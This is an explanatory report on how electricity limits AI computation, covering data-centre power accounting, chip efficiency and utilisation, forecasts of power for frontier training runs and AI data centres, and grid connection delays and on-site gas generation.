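# Electricity as a limit on AI scaling: hydropower sites, fusion and FLOP per joule

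## How electricity is turned into AI computation

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as those behind chatbots, are very large collections of numbers, and making or using a model requires arithmetic on those numbers. Companies do this arithmetic on specialised chips, which they install by the hundred thousand in data centres. Over the past decade, developers have found that models tend to become more capable as the computation behind them grows. Increasing that computation, known as scaling, takes more chips and more electricity to run them. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, ranks a site that Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle, Indiana, first. In November 2026 the site could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computers, more than the average of about 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego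 uses.

A company's electricity supply limits how much computation it can do. The limit depends on how long the supply runs, how much of the electricity reaches the computers, how much arithmetic the chips can do per unit of energy, and how much of the chips' capacity real workloads use.

### Energy, power and operations

Power is the rate at which something uses energy. Energy is measured in joules and power in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. Electricity bills list energy in kilowatt-hours (kWh). One kWh is 3.6 million joules, the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour.

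The distinction between power and energy matters in a data centre because a job that draws more power can use less energy in total. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained the same image classifier twice on a server with eight Nvidia H100 AI chips. When they fed the server 512 images at a time, it drew a median of 4.68 kW, took more than 26 hours and used 123 kWh. With 4,096 images at a time, the draw rose to 6.26 kW, but the job finished in about five hours and used 30 kWh.

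Computation, like electricity, is measured both as a total and as a rate. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps done per second. Nearly all the FLOP in an AI model come from multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2MNK FLOP, because the chip computes MNK products and adds each one to a running total.

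Training and inference both consist of such multiplications. A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. It starts with random weights, feeds data through the model, measures the error in the predictions, adjusts the weights and repeats. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do tasks. It uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or a piece of one), so it takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token. Training must also work backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, which adds roughly 4 more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore uses 6 FLOP per weight per token for training, and counts only the weights active for a given token, since many recent models use a fraction of their weights at a time. *What you need to know about AI energy use*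 (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier training runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP and a single chatbot reply at about 10¹⁴.

A FLOP count is hard to interpret without the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. Sixteen-bit numbers (FP16) are more precise than 8-bit (FP8) or 4-bit (FP4) numbers, but computing with them uses more energy. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 list 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8. Both figures assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros in a matrix. Without sparsity they halve, so the H100's FP16 peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, or roughly 10¹⁵. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates uses the 8-bit figure without sparsity, on the understanding that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers.

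### From the substation to the chip

Electricity reaches a data centre at medium voltage, for example 35,000 volts. In the usual arrangement, as Nvidia describes it, transformers step this down to about 415 volts. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, which conditions it and uses stored energy to cover short outages. Distribution units and busways carry it to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, where power supplies convert the alternating current into the direct current that chips need. Every conversion loses some energy as heat, and Nvidia says the end-to-end efficiency of traditional systems can be below 90%. Nvidia is promoting its own alternative, which distributes direct current at 800 volts and eliminates several conversions.

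The equipment along this path also has to keep the supply steady. According to Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* for H100 installations, each server has six internal power supplies and shuts down if fewer than four are live. If one server in a large job fails, the job stops on every server running it. Nvidia therefore asks for three power feeds to every rack where an interruption would lose work, backed by generators and uninterruptible power supplies.

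Nearly all the energy that enters the chips leaves them as heat. An Nvidia rack with 72 chips uses more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. The cabinet is only a little over two metres tall, and fans cannot remove heat that concentrated. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes how liquid cooling removes it. Coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, then leaves the rack and passes its heat to a loop of water. Chillers then move the heat outdoors, either to a cooling tower, where water evaporates, or to coils with outside air blowing over them. The coils use less water than the tower but generally require more electricity.

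A site's IT power is the power capacity its computing hardware needs, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power of the whole facility divided by its IT power. A PUE of 1.2 means that for every 100 watts going to the computers, another 20 go to pumps, chillers, transformers and lights.

Published PUE values differ partly because they measure different things. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates an annual average of 1.145 for American facilities serving AI equipment in 2024, against 1.45 for all the country's data centres. Anyone sizing a grid connection needs the ratio at full load on a hot day, which is higher. Epoch AI assumes this peak is 1.2 at the sites of large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 elsewhere. PUE also understates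 the overhead, because the fans and power supplies inside a server count as IT equipment.

AI chips use only part of a server's power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip. The difference goes to ordinary processors, memory, networking and fans. Epoch estimates that network switches and management computers outside the servers add about 14%. With these included, each H100 accounts for roughly 1.4 kW of IT power, twice what the chip itself draws.

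Real servers draw less power than their rating, which is a maximum. The server that Latif and colleagues tested never drew more than 8.5 kW, even in a stress test, and drew 1.86 kW when idle. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines those measurements with data from jobs running on many servers at once, and reports that even demanding training averaged no more than 76% of the rating. Operators who plan by the rating therefore leave capacity unused. At Brookhaven National Laboratory, where Latif and colleagues made their measurements, racks wired for five such servers could have powered a sixth and still kept the intended safety margin.

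### Utilisation

A chip's peak FLOP/s assumes that its arithmetic units are busy in every cycle. In practice they often stand idle while numbers travel between memory and processor, or between one chip and another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real workload achieves. For training, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it in effect as:

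utilisation = (tokens processed per second × FLOP needed per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

By the rule above, training a model with 100 billion active weights takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If each H100 in the cluster processes 667 tokens a second, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, which is 40% of its FP16 peak.

Monitoring software often reports a different kind of utilisation, the percentage of time a chip is doing anything at all. Latif and colleagues recorded 93% on this measure while training a language model. It can stay high even when the chip is mostly moving data and performing far fewer FLOP per second than it could.

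Forty per cent utilization is reasonable for a well-run training job, but many jobs fall short of it. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Nvidia's own large clusters, where training averaged about 20% over two weeks. Engineers consider 35–50% healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported a figure, and some of those figures were wrong. One job on 288 chips showed 54% because the software had miscounted the operations the model required, while hardware counters put it near 26%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for a recent training run on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts.

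Hardware use is harder to estimate for inference. A model writes its reply one token at a time and must read its weights from memory for each token, so data movement is often the bottleneck. Operators must also install enough servers for the busiest hour, and many of these are partly idle for the rest of the day. Smith and colleagues assume that inference servers will average 20% of their maximum computing intensity in 2030, compared with 80% for training clusters. Their measure counts idle hours and differs from utilisation in the formula above. They based the assumption on conversations with people in the industry and acknowledge that they have no verifiable data to support it. Idle servers also use energy. Smith and colleagues put an idle AI server's power draw at 20% of its rating, while some of the experts they consulted thought it could reach 50% where operators keep servers ready for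 instant replies.

### The computation identity

With these quantities, the computation that a site can do is:

**computation = facility power ÷ PUE × time × peak FLOP per joule of IT power × utilisation**

Dividing a facility's power by its PUE gives IT power, in joules per second. Multiplying IT power by time gives energy in joules, and multiplying that energy by FLOP per joule gives FLOP. FLOP per joule, which equals FLOP/s per watt, depends on which power is counted. The H100's peak in FP16 is about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule if only the chip's 700 watts are counted, and half that, about 7 × 10¹¹, if all IT power is counted.

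This example uses a facility filled with H100s that draws 1 GW for 100 days, with a PUE of 1.2. Nvidia presented the H100 generation in 2022 and newer chips do more computation per joule, but analysts still state a site's capacity in H100-equivalents.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1 GW ÷ 1.2 | 833 MW |
| Number of chips | 833 MW ÷ 1.4 kW | about 595,000 |
| Peak speed | 595,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
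| Speed on real work | 40% of peak | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Computation in 100 days | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds | about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

That is about twenty times the 10²⁶ FLOP that Ostrovsky gives for a recent frontier training run. At full power, the facility would use 2.4 billion kWh over the period. Actual use would probably be lower, since servers run below their ratings and, as Epoch AI notes, data centres typically average 60–80% of their capacity. The example therefore describes what an electricity connection of a given size can support, which is the relevant quantity when connections are scarce.

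The result depends much more on numerical precision and utilisation than on PUE. Training in FP8 would double it if utilisation stayed the same, while utilisation of 20%, as in Nvidia's own clusters, would halve it. A PUE of 1.4 would lower it by only 14%, and eliminating facility overhead entirely would raise it by only 20%. Cooling engineers have already achieved most of the possible savings, so the larger remaining gains are in the chips and the software that keeps them busy.

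### Where a site's power goes

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that AI chips use about 40% of the power in a frontier data centre. The estimate multiplies three overheads for sites built around Nvidia's GB200 system, a successor to the H100. A server needs 1.53 times the power of its AI chips, all the IT equipment needs 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the whole facility at peak needs 1.4 times the power of the IT equipment. The product is 2.44, so the chips' share is 1 ÷ 2.44, or 41%. In the H100 example, a 700-watt chip needs 1,400 watts of IT power and 1,680 watts of facility power, so its share is 42%.

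| Share of facility power at peak | Epoch AI's estimate (GB200) | 1 GW example (H100) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 41% | 42% |
| Rest of the server | 22% | 34% |
| Other IT equipment | 9% | 7% |
| Cooling, electrical losses and other | 29% | 17% |

(The GB200 column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

The totals agree more closely than the parts because the example's lower PUE offsets the extra power the H100 server uses for its own fans and other components. Epoch's shares come from Nvidia's specifications and a reference design, so individual sites will differ. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, gives a higher range of 50–60% for the largest cloud companies' data centres. Differences in PUE probably explain much of the gap. Google's sites averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, and using that instead of 1.4 in Epoch's calculation raises the chips' share to 53%.

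### The electricity bill and the hardware bill

Electricity costs little compared with the equipment that uses it. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) estimates a capital cost of $3.5 billion for 92 MW of IT power at a hydropower-supplied site under construction in northern Norway. Epoch bases this estimate on a general price of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power rather than on the site's contracts. Of that $38 billion, $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and electrical works.

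Spread evenly over five years, $3.5 billion comes to $700 million a year. With a PUE of 1.2, the site would draw 110 MW and use about 970 million kWh in a year at full load. At 10 cents per kWh, the upper end of what Epoch reports for other parts of Europe, that electricity would cost $97 million, or about 12% of the combined annual cost. At the 4 to 5 cents Epoch reports for Narvik, it would cost between $39 million and $48 million.

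Five years is a crude assumption, since buildings outlast servers and capital carries interest, but the two corrections nearly cancel. Epoch AI's separate cost model of a 1 GW American site sets annual capital costs, including interest, at 24% of the purchase price for servers and networks and 13% for the facility. At those rates, Narvik's capital would cost about $720 million a year. The American site costs $8.5 billion a year in total. The model assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kWh, a PUE of 1.14 and an average load of 71%, which imply an electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7% of the total. If the IT equipment lasted only three years, the total would rise to about $13 billion and electricity's share would be smaller still.

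A company in this position has little reason to hold out for cheap power. If the price at Narvik doubled from 10 to 20 cents, the extra $97 million a year would equal the capital cost of leaving the finished site idle for seven weeks. Paying double is therefore better if it brings the power more than seven weeks sooner for each year the high price lasts, even before counting the revenue or research lost by waiting. Ostrovsky likewise reasons that operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power, and reports that the bottleneck for AI companies has been grid connection points.

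Even with enough money, a new grid connection or power plant takes time to approve and build, so a shortage of electricity mainly causes delay. Each month without power prevents the 1 GW facility in the example from performing about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

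## How much power frontier training and inference use

The 1 GW facility in the worked example is about the size of the largest AI site now running. The publicly documented training runs that used the most power drew about a seventh of that, and all the world's AI data centres together could draw about 30 GW.

### One training run

The most detailed public forecast of power use by individual training runs is *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI carried out for EPRI, an American non-profit that researches electricity. The forecast counts the peak power of the whole data centre, including cooling. On that measure, the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4 drew 22 MW in early 2023. The largest documented runs produced Grok 3 and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in 2025. They used at least 100,000 H100s at a site in Memphis, Tennessee, with a peak capacity of about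 150 MW.

Between 2018 and 2025, power for the leading runs grew about 2.2-fold a year, and the computation in them grew about 4.2-fold. The computation identity explains the difference. If PUE and utilisation stay the same, it implies:

**growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in FLOP per joule)**

EPRI's illustration assumes that training computation grows fourfold a year, training runs get 26% longer each year, and hardware does 40% more computation per joule each year. Power would then grow by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.40), or about 2.27, each year, which is close to the trend in the power data.

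EPRI assumes that computation will keep growing 4.2-fold a year to 2030, but expects run length to grow more slowly, at 10–20% a year. Frontier runs already last around 100 days. A run longer than 14 or 15 months would produce a worse model than one that started later, with better chips and algorithms, and finished at the same time. Competition between developers favours much shorter runs. EPRI also assumes that hardware will improve by 33–52% a year. The higher figure includes a one-off doubling from the move to 8-bit training.

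If computation grows 4.2-fold a year, the fastest gains in run length and hardware efficiency give power growth of 4.2 ÷ (1.20 × 1.52), or 2.3-fold a year. The slowest gains give 4.2 ÷ (1.10 × 1.33), or 2.9-fold. EPRI also varied the growth in computation, sampling all three rates at random. Median power growth was 2.6-fold a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9.

These differences in annual growth compound quickly. EPRI's trendline is at about 80 MW at the start of 2025. Five years later, that becomes 4.1 GW at 2.2-fold annual growth, 9.5 GW at 2.6-fold and 16 GW at 2.9-fold. EPRI accordingly forecasts 1–2 GW for the largest run in 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030, though it considers the upper end of the 2030 range less achievable.

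The upper part of the range depends on how companies would react if runs stopped getting longer. They could build bigger clusters to keep computation on trend, as the forecast assumes, or accept slower growth. EPRI acknowledges this and offers the historical 2.2-fold trend as a more conservative alternative. It also reports that the power capacity of leading AI supercomputers has grown only 1.95-fold a year. At that rate, 80 MW would become 2.3 GW by 2030. Some of those machines served scientific research rather than commercial AI, so this figure may be too low for frontier developers.

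EPRI does not model limits on power supply, and it treats continued growth in computation as a simplification. The Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion, and a cluster that kept to the trend until 2030 could cost hundreds of billions. EPRI expects that fourfold annual growth will almost certainly end by the 2030s. 4 GW is therefore a better-supported estimate for 2030 than 10 GW or more.

### The largest sites

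In Epoch AI's ranking for November 2026, New Carlisle has 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at about 824 MW. Epoch infers IT power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images or, where it knows the chips, from their number and type. It expects an estimate to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that range is about 740 to 1,450 MW, so its lead over Colossus 2 is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

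The table compares these estimates with the plans EPRI listed in August 2025. Most of the figures for those plans are a site's announced peak capacity, which may include cooling.

| Site and main user | Plan in August 2025 | IT power in November 2026 | IT power when complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Anthropic) | 450 MW in 2025, later 2.2 GW | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | over 1 GW, no date | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
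| Stargate Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 1.2 GW in 2026 | 824 MW | outside Epoch's top five |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin (Microsoft and OpenAI) | 1.5 GW in 2027, possibly cancelled or delayed | partly running | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 1.5 GW by the end of 2027 | none | 1,632 MW in 2028 |

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is a 2.3-fold increase each year, about the same as for the power used in training runs.

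The largest site that Epoch tracks, Fairwater Wisconsin, will have about 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028. At a peak PUE of 1.2, it would need about 2.7 GW including cooling, which is how EPRI measures power. That exceeds the 1–2 GW training run that EPRI forecasts for 2028 but is a third less than 4 GW. New Carlisle could already support a run of about 1.2 GW if Anthropic devoted the whole site to it.

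There is still time to close the gap. Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started. By its count, Colossus 2 went from no computing capacity in February 2025 to its present size in 21 months, so a site for 2030 could break ground in 2028. Meta has also discussed expanding Hyperion to 5 GW but has not given a date.

However, the plans suggest that growth in site power will slow. If the record for IT power at one site kept doubling every ten months from November 2026, the largest site would have about 3.6 GW by May 2028, compared with the 2.3 GW planned for Fairwater. A developer that wants 4 GW for one run in 2030 will have to start a larger site within about two years or divide the run between sites. Otherwise, the largest run will use less power than EPRI forecast.

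### All AI data centres

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of power capacity in the last quarter of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. A few months earlier, EPRI had assumed 10 GW for 2025, half of it in the United States. The difference comes partly from growth during the year and partly from the method of counting, but EPRI's starting point now looks low.

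EPRI projected 2030 capacity from that 10 GW in several ways. Extrapolating the growth in installed chips gave 120 GW worldwide, and an aggressive expansion of chip production gave 140 GW. If capital spending kept growing at 40% a year, capacity would reach 100 GW. A Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, in which spending grew by only 5% a year, gave 60 GW.

Spending is already rising faster than in the lowest projection, in which Bloomberg Intelligence expected $525 billion of AI investment in 2032. Five technology companies alone spent more than $400 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects a further 75% increase in 2026, to around $700 billion. Some of that money pays for things other than AI, so the companies' spending is not strictly comparable with the projection.

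The IEA measures data centres' annual electricity use rather than their capacity. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it puts the consumption of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kWh each) in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The trade publisher Enlit gives the IEA's 2025 figure as 465 TWh. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

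Dividing these figures by the 8,760 hours in a year gives average power, which can be compared with Epoch's figures. If 465 TWh is three times the 2025 level, AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh in 2025, an average of 18 GW. That is consistent with 30 GW of capacity at the end of the year, because data centres average 60–80% of capacity and much of this capacity opened during the year. For 2030, 465 TWh is an average of 53 GW, which would require 66–88 GW of capacity.

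The IEA's projection is somewhat lower than the 100 GW or more that Epoch AI considered plausible in its summary of the EPRI study. It is far lower than Ostrovsky's extrapolation, which assumes that nothing constrains growth and in which American AI data centres alone could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade. The IEA projects a tripling in five years, or growth of 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. It expects this slowdown because electrical equipment, grid connections, advanced chips and memory are all in short supply, and it says demand could exceed its projection after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

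### Chatbot requests and agents

Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours (Wh) to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. An average American household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use.

Arithmetic accounts for only a small part of the 0.6 Wh. At its FP16 peak, an H100 performs about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule of IT energy, so the 10¹⁴ FLOP in a reply take about 140 joules, or 0.04 Wh. Cooling and model development add to this, and chips waiting for data or users probably add a great deal.

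Simple requests like these can account for only a small part of the industry's power use. Roughly a billion people used ChatGPT each week in June 2026. If each of them sent ten such requests a day, the requests would use 6 million kWh a day, an average of 250 MW. That is less than 2% of the 18 GW that the IEA's figures imply for 2025.

Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, use far more energy than chatbots because they take in longer inputs, reason for longer and produce more text. Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes software, is an example. At 2 FLOP per active weight, the 10¹⁴ FLOP of a chatbot reply cover about 500 tokens for a model with 100 billion active weights. An agent that processed a million tokens with the same model would do 2,000 times as much arithmetic. If energy rose in proportion, the task would take 1.2 kWh, about 4% of an American household's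 daily use. Software can lower the total by storing and reusing some of the work on text the model has already read.

The IEA reports that reasoning, agentic and video tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text generation. Forecasts of inference demand therefore depend less on how many people use AI than on how much work they give it. The IEA is asking technology companies to disclose energy use more systematically, because outsiders cannot observe the mix of tasks.

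### Final runs, experiments and service

Developers also use computation for experiments, which guide the design of later models. In August 2025, Epoch AI judged that AI's power was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. The evidence from individual companies, which EPRI collects, is thin and inconsistent:

| Company | Period | Training | Inference | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
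| Google (energy) | three years to about 2022 | 40% | 60% | not separated |
| Facebook (power capacity) | published in 2022 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| OpenAI (projected spending) | 2024 | $3 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |

The Google and Facebook figures date from before ChatGPT, when both companies used AI mainly for other purposes. OpenAI's figure for experiments spreads the cost of computing over several years, so it may not match the computation done in 2024.

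Ostrovsky reports that final training runs, which produce the released models, took less than 25% of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If development uses two-thirds of all computation, as an equal three-way split implies, final runs use less than a sixth of the total. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's split unless its "training" category also includes smaller models and runs that developers abandoned.

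If one training run used 4 GW, the AI industry as a whole would need much more. Several companies would be training models of similar size, and each would also need capacity to run experiments and serve customers. EPRI estimates that an industry with multi-gigawatt runs would need at least tens of gigawatts. A cluster also keeps drawing power after a run ends, because it is too expensive to leave idle and its owner moves other work onto it.

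Inference's share may grow as agents spread. EPRI cites a theoretical argument that this shift will be limited, because more training can make a model cheaper to run or more capable, which gives a company with many customers more reason to train as well. The argument depends on larger training runs continuing to bring these gains. If the gains stopped while use kept growing, inference's share would rise.

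### The rebound effect

According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while the total has kept rising. Economists call this the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes a service cheaper, people use more of it, and the extra use cancels some or all of the saving. In AI, the extra use has exceeded the saving. The IEA's figures also show people moving to new kinds of task. Over the past year, major providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue.

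Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every ten months for power. Computing capacity therefore grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so each watt supports about 43% more computation each year. That is close to the annual gain in chip efficiency. If companies had held computing capacity constant, the power needed at the largest site would have fallen by about 30% a year. Instead, they used the whole gain to do more computation and also bought more power.

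Lower electricity bills can explain only a little of this, since electricity is roughly a tenth of a site's cost. Hardware prices matter more. New chips do about 40% more computation per joule each year and about 30% more per dollar. EPRI notes that these gains roughly cancel, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as before. Electricity use therefore depends on how much companies spend on chips, and better chips reduce it only if companies spend less.

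Efficiency gains have not so far reduced AI's total power use. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released models that took about a tenth of the training computation of comparable American ones. One of them needed only about 3 MW to train. All the large American cloud companies then announced substantial increases in AI investment for that year. They might have done so anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to greater efficiency.

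### The case that forecasts overshoot

In the years to 2018, computing in the world's data centres grew by 550%, but efficiency gains held the rise in their electricity use to 6%. The energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) cites this in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* to warn that utilities and investors may build far more power supply than AI will need.

Lovins's main precedent is the American coal industry's 1999 claim that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Senior officials believed it. Between 1997 and 2003, companies ordered more than 225 GW of new generating capacity, partly in expectation of this demand, and most of it proved unnecessary. Demand took a decade or two to catch up. In 2024, data centres used only about 4.5% of American electricity.

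Utilities have continued to overestimate demand. Lovins cites a review by the research group RMI, which found that American utilities' ten-year forecasts between 2006 and 2023 were 17% too high on average. Duplicate and speculative requests for power inflate today's forecasts further. A developer may apply in several places for one project, and landowners apply hoping to sell to a data-centre company, since applying is usually free. The utility AEP reportedly received requests for 80–90 GW, of which a former Microsoft energy executive thought only 15 GW was likely to be real. Lovins also expected the energy used per AI response to keep falling by about 75% a year.

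Figures available in May 2025 gave this view some support. American electricity use fell in 2023 and rose by about 2% in 2024, and data centres accounted for a modest part of the increase. Lovins thought their share of growth over the rest of the decade could plausibly be a quarter, compared with half to three-quarters in many forecasts.

Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Total American demand rose by 2%, more than three times the average rate of the previous decade. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that worldwide electricity demand grew by 17% for data centres, matching the IEA's earlier projection, and by 3% overall.

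Large projects have also gone ahead, and four of the five sites in the table above are running at least in part. Stargate Abilene's 824 MW of IT power comes to between 1.0 and 1.15 GW with cooling, close to the 1.2 GW planned for 2026. Fairwater Wisconsin, which EPRI listed as possibly cancelled, is now the largest site under construction. However, these projects belong to the richest companies, so their progress is weak evidence that the thousands of megawatts requested by speculators will be built. Even OpenAI's Stargate programme had only 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, out of more than 9 GW projected for 2029, according to Epoch AI.

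Evidence since 2025 most weakens Lovins's argument from efficiency. The IEA estimates that energy per task has been falling by at least 90% a year, faster than Lovins assumed, yet that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Falling energy per task is therefore a poor reason to expect total demand to level off while companies keep raising their spending.

Lovins's warning about requests for power has held up better. The IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook* equates the demand of fewer than 100 data-centre projects with the United Kingdom's peak demand, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026). The IEA does not expect every planned project to go ahead. It also notes that data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so construction depends on investor sentiment.

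Whoever pays for the power plants bears the greatest financial risk. A gas or nuclear plant takes 20 to 30 years to repay its cost, much longer than AI chips remain in use, and growth through 2026 is weak evidence about demand in the 2040s. Lovins proposes that state regulators require data-centre developers to guarantee their payments for power with bonds or insurance. Other customers would then not have to pay for plants the data centres turned out not to need.

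## Getting electricity to an AI data centre

American power plants can generate up to 1,318 GW, more than forty times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. Yet developers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, can wait up to seven years for power. Both American figures come from *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

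A data centre needs enough generation in its region when demand peaks. It also needs enough lines and transformers to carry that power to its substation. Either can be in short supply at a site even when the country has plenty.

Generation runs short because much of the 1,318 GW is not firm power, which customers can count on at any hour of the year. PJM, which operates the largest American grid, estimates that when demand peaks, nuclear plants contribute 95% of their maximum output, gas plants 78%, onshore wind 34% and solar 13%. CSIS applied these percentages to the whole country and found that effective capacity had stagnated since 2010, although maximum capacity had grown by 172 GW, because wind and solar had largely replaced coal. The calculation is rough, since other grids use different percentages.

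Transmission is a more local problem. In *For data centers, a little flexibility goes a long way* (Roberts, 2026), the Princeton energy researcher Jesse Jenkins explains that connecting a gigawatt at one point is like adding a large city there. It changes how power flows through the surrounding network and can overload equipment far from the site. A data centre can't use cheap power from the far side of an overloaded line.

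### From application to connection

Power plants and large electricity users wait in separate interconnection queues but go through similar steps, which *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) describes. After a developer applies, engineers model the grid at peak demand with the new project on it. This system impact study identifies the lines and transformers that would overload and estimates the cost of upgrading them. The developer uses the estimate to decide whether to continue. If it does, engineers work out how to connect the project physically and quote a second price. The developer then signs an interconnection agreement, and the utility starts building.

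The best data on waiting times for grid connections are for power plants. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Paperwork and studies take up much of that time. The median time from application to agreement was 34 months for agreements signed in 2023. These delays also affect data centres, because a region with no spare generation must connect new plants before it can supply new users.

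Withdrawals slow the studies. Each study assumes that the upgrades for earlier projects will go ahead. If an earlier developer drops out, its upgrades may never happen, and engineers may have to redo the studies for every project behind it. In one extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000, partly because some were duplicate or speculative applications of the kind Lovins described. Long waits and unpredictable costs encourage more such applications, which lengthens the queue.

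In October 2025, data centres with a total demand of 143.5 GW were seeking connections to ERCOT, the grid that supplies 90% of Texas's electricity. The highest demand ERCOT had ever served was 85.9 GW. Most of these projects will probably not be built as proposed, but engineers cannot easily tell which ones will be.

Grid operators have tried to shorten the queues by requiring deposits and proof that the developer has land. The deposits may deter speculators, but they can be small for a company planning to spend billions. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which operates a grid in the central United States, charges large users a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit for its main study. Many operators also now study projects in clusters, so that one withdrawal matters less and several projects share the cost of a large upgrade.

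Construction also has to wait for equipment. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) cites a federal advisory council's finding that transformers took two to five years to arrive in mid-2024, up from less than a year in 2020. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University, gives a wait of four to five years in 2026. It also reports that the utility AEP Ohio has paused all new data-centre connections because its grid cannot handle them.

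### On-site gas

When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. Instead of waiting for more grid power, the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines there. This is called on-site generation, because power plants at the data centre supply it without using the public grid. Ostrovsky reports that this approach let xAI get a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days.

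xAI intended the turbines as a bridge. Once the utility had upgraded the connection, the site would switch to grid power, which is more reliable and on average cheaper, and keep the turbines for emergencies. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene follows the same sequence, according to Epoch AI. The approach is popular: Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centres are considering some form of off-grid supply.

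That popularity has created a queue for turbines. Building a gas plant can take as little as a year, but CSIS found in 2025 that the main manufacturers had orders stretching past 2028. A developer ordering then was unlikely to have a working plant before 2030. Some companies have turned to refurbished jet engines and marine diesel engines, which use more fuel per unit of electricity than a large modern gas plant.

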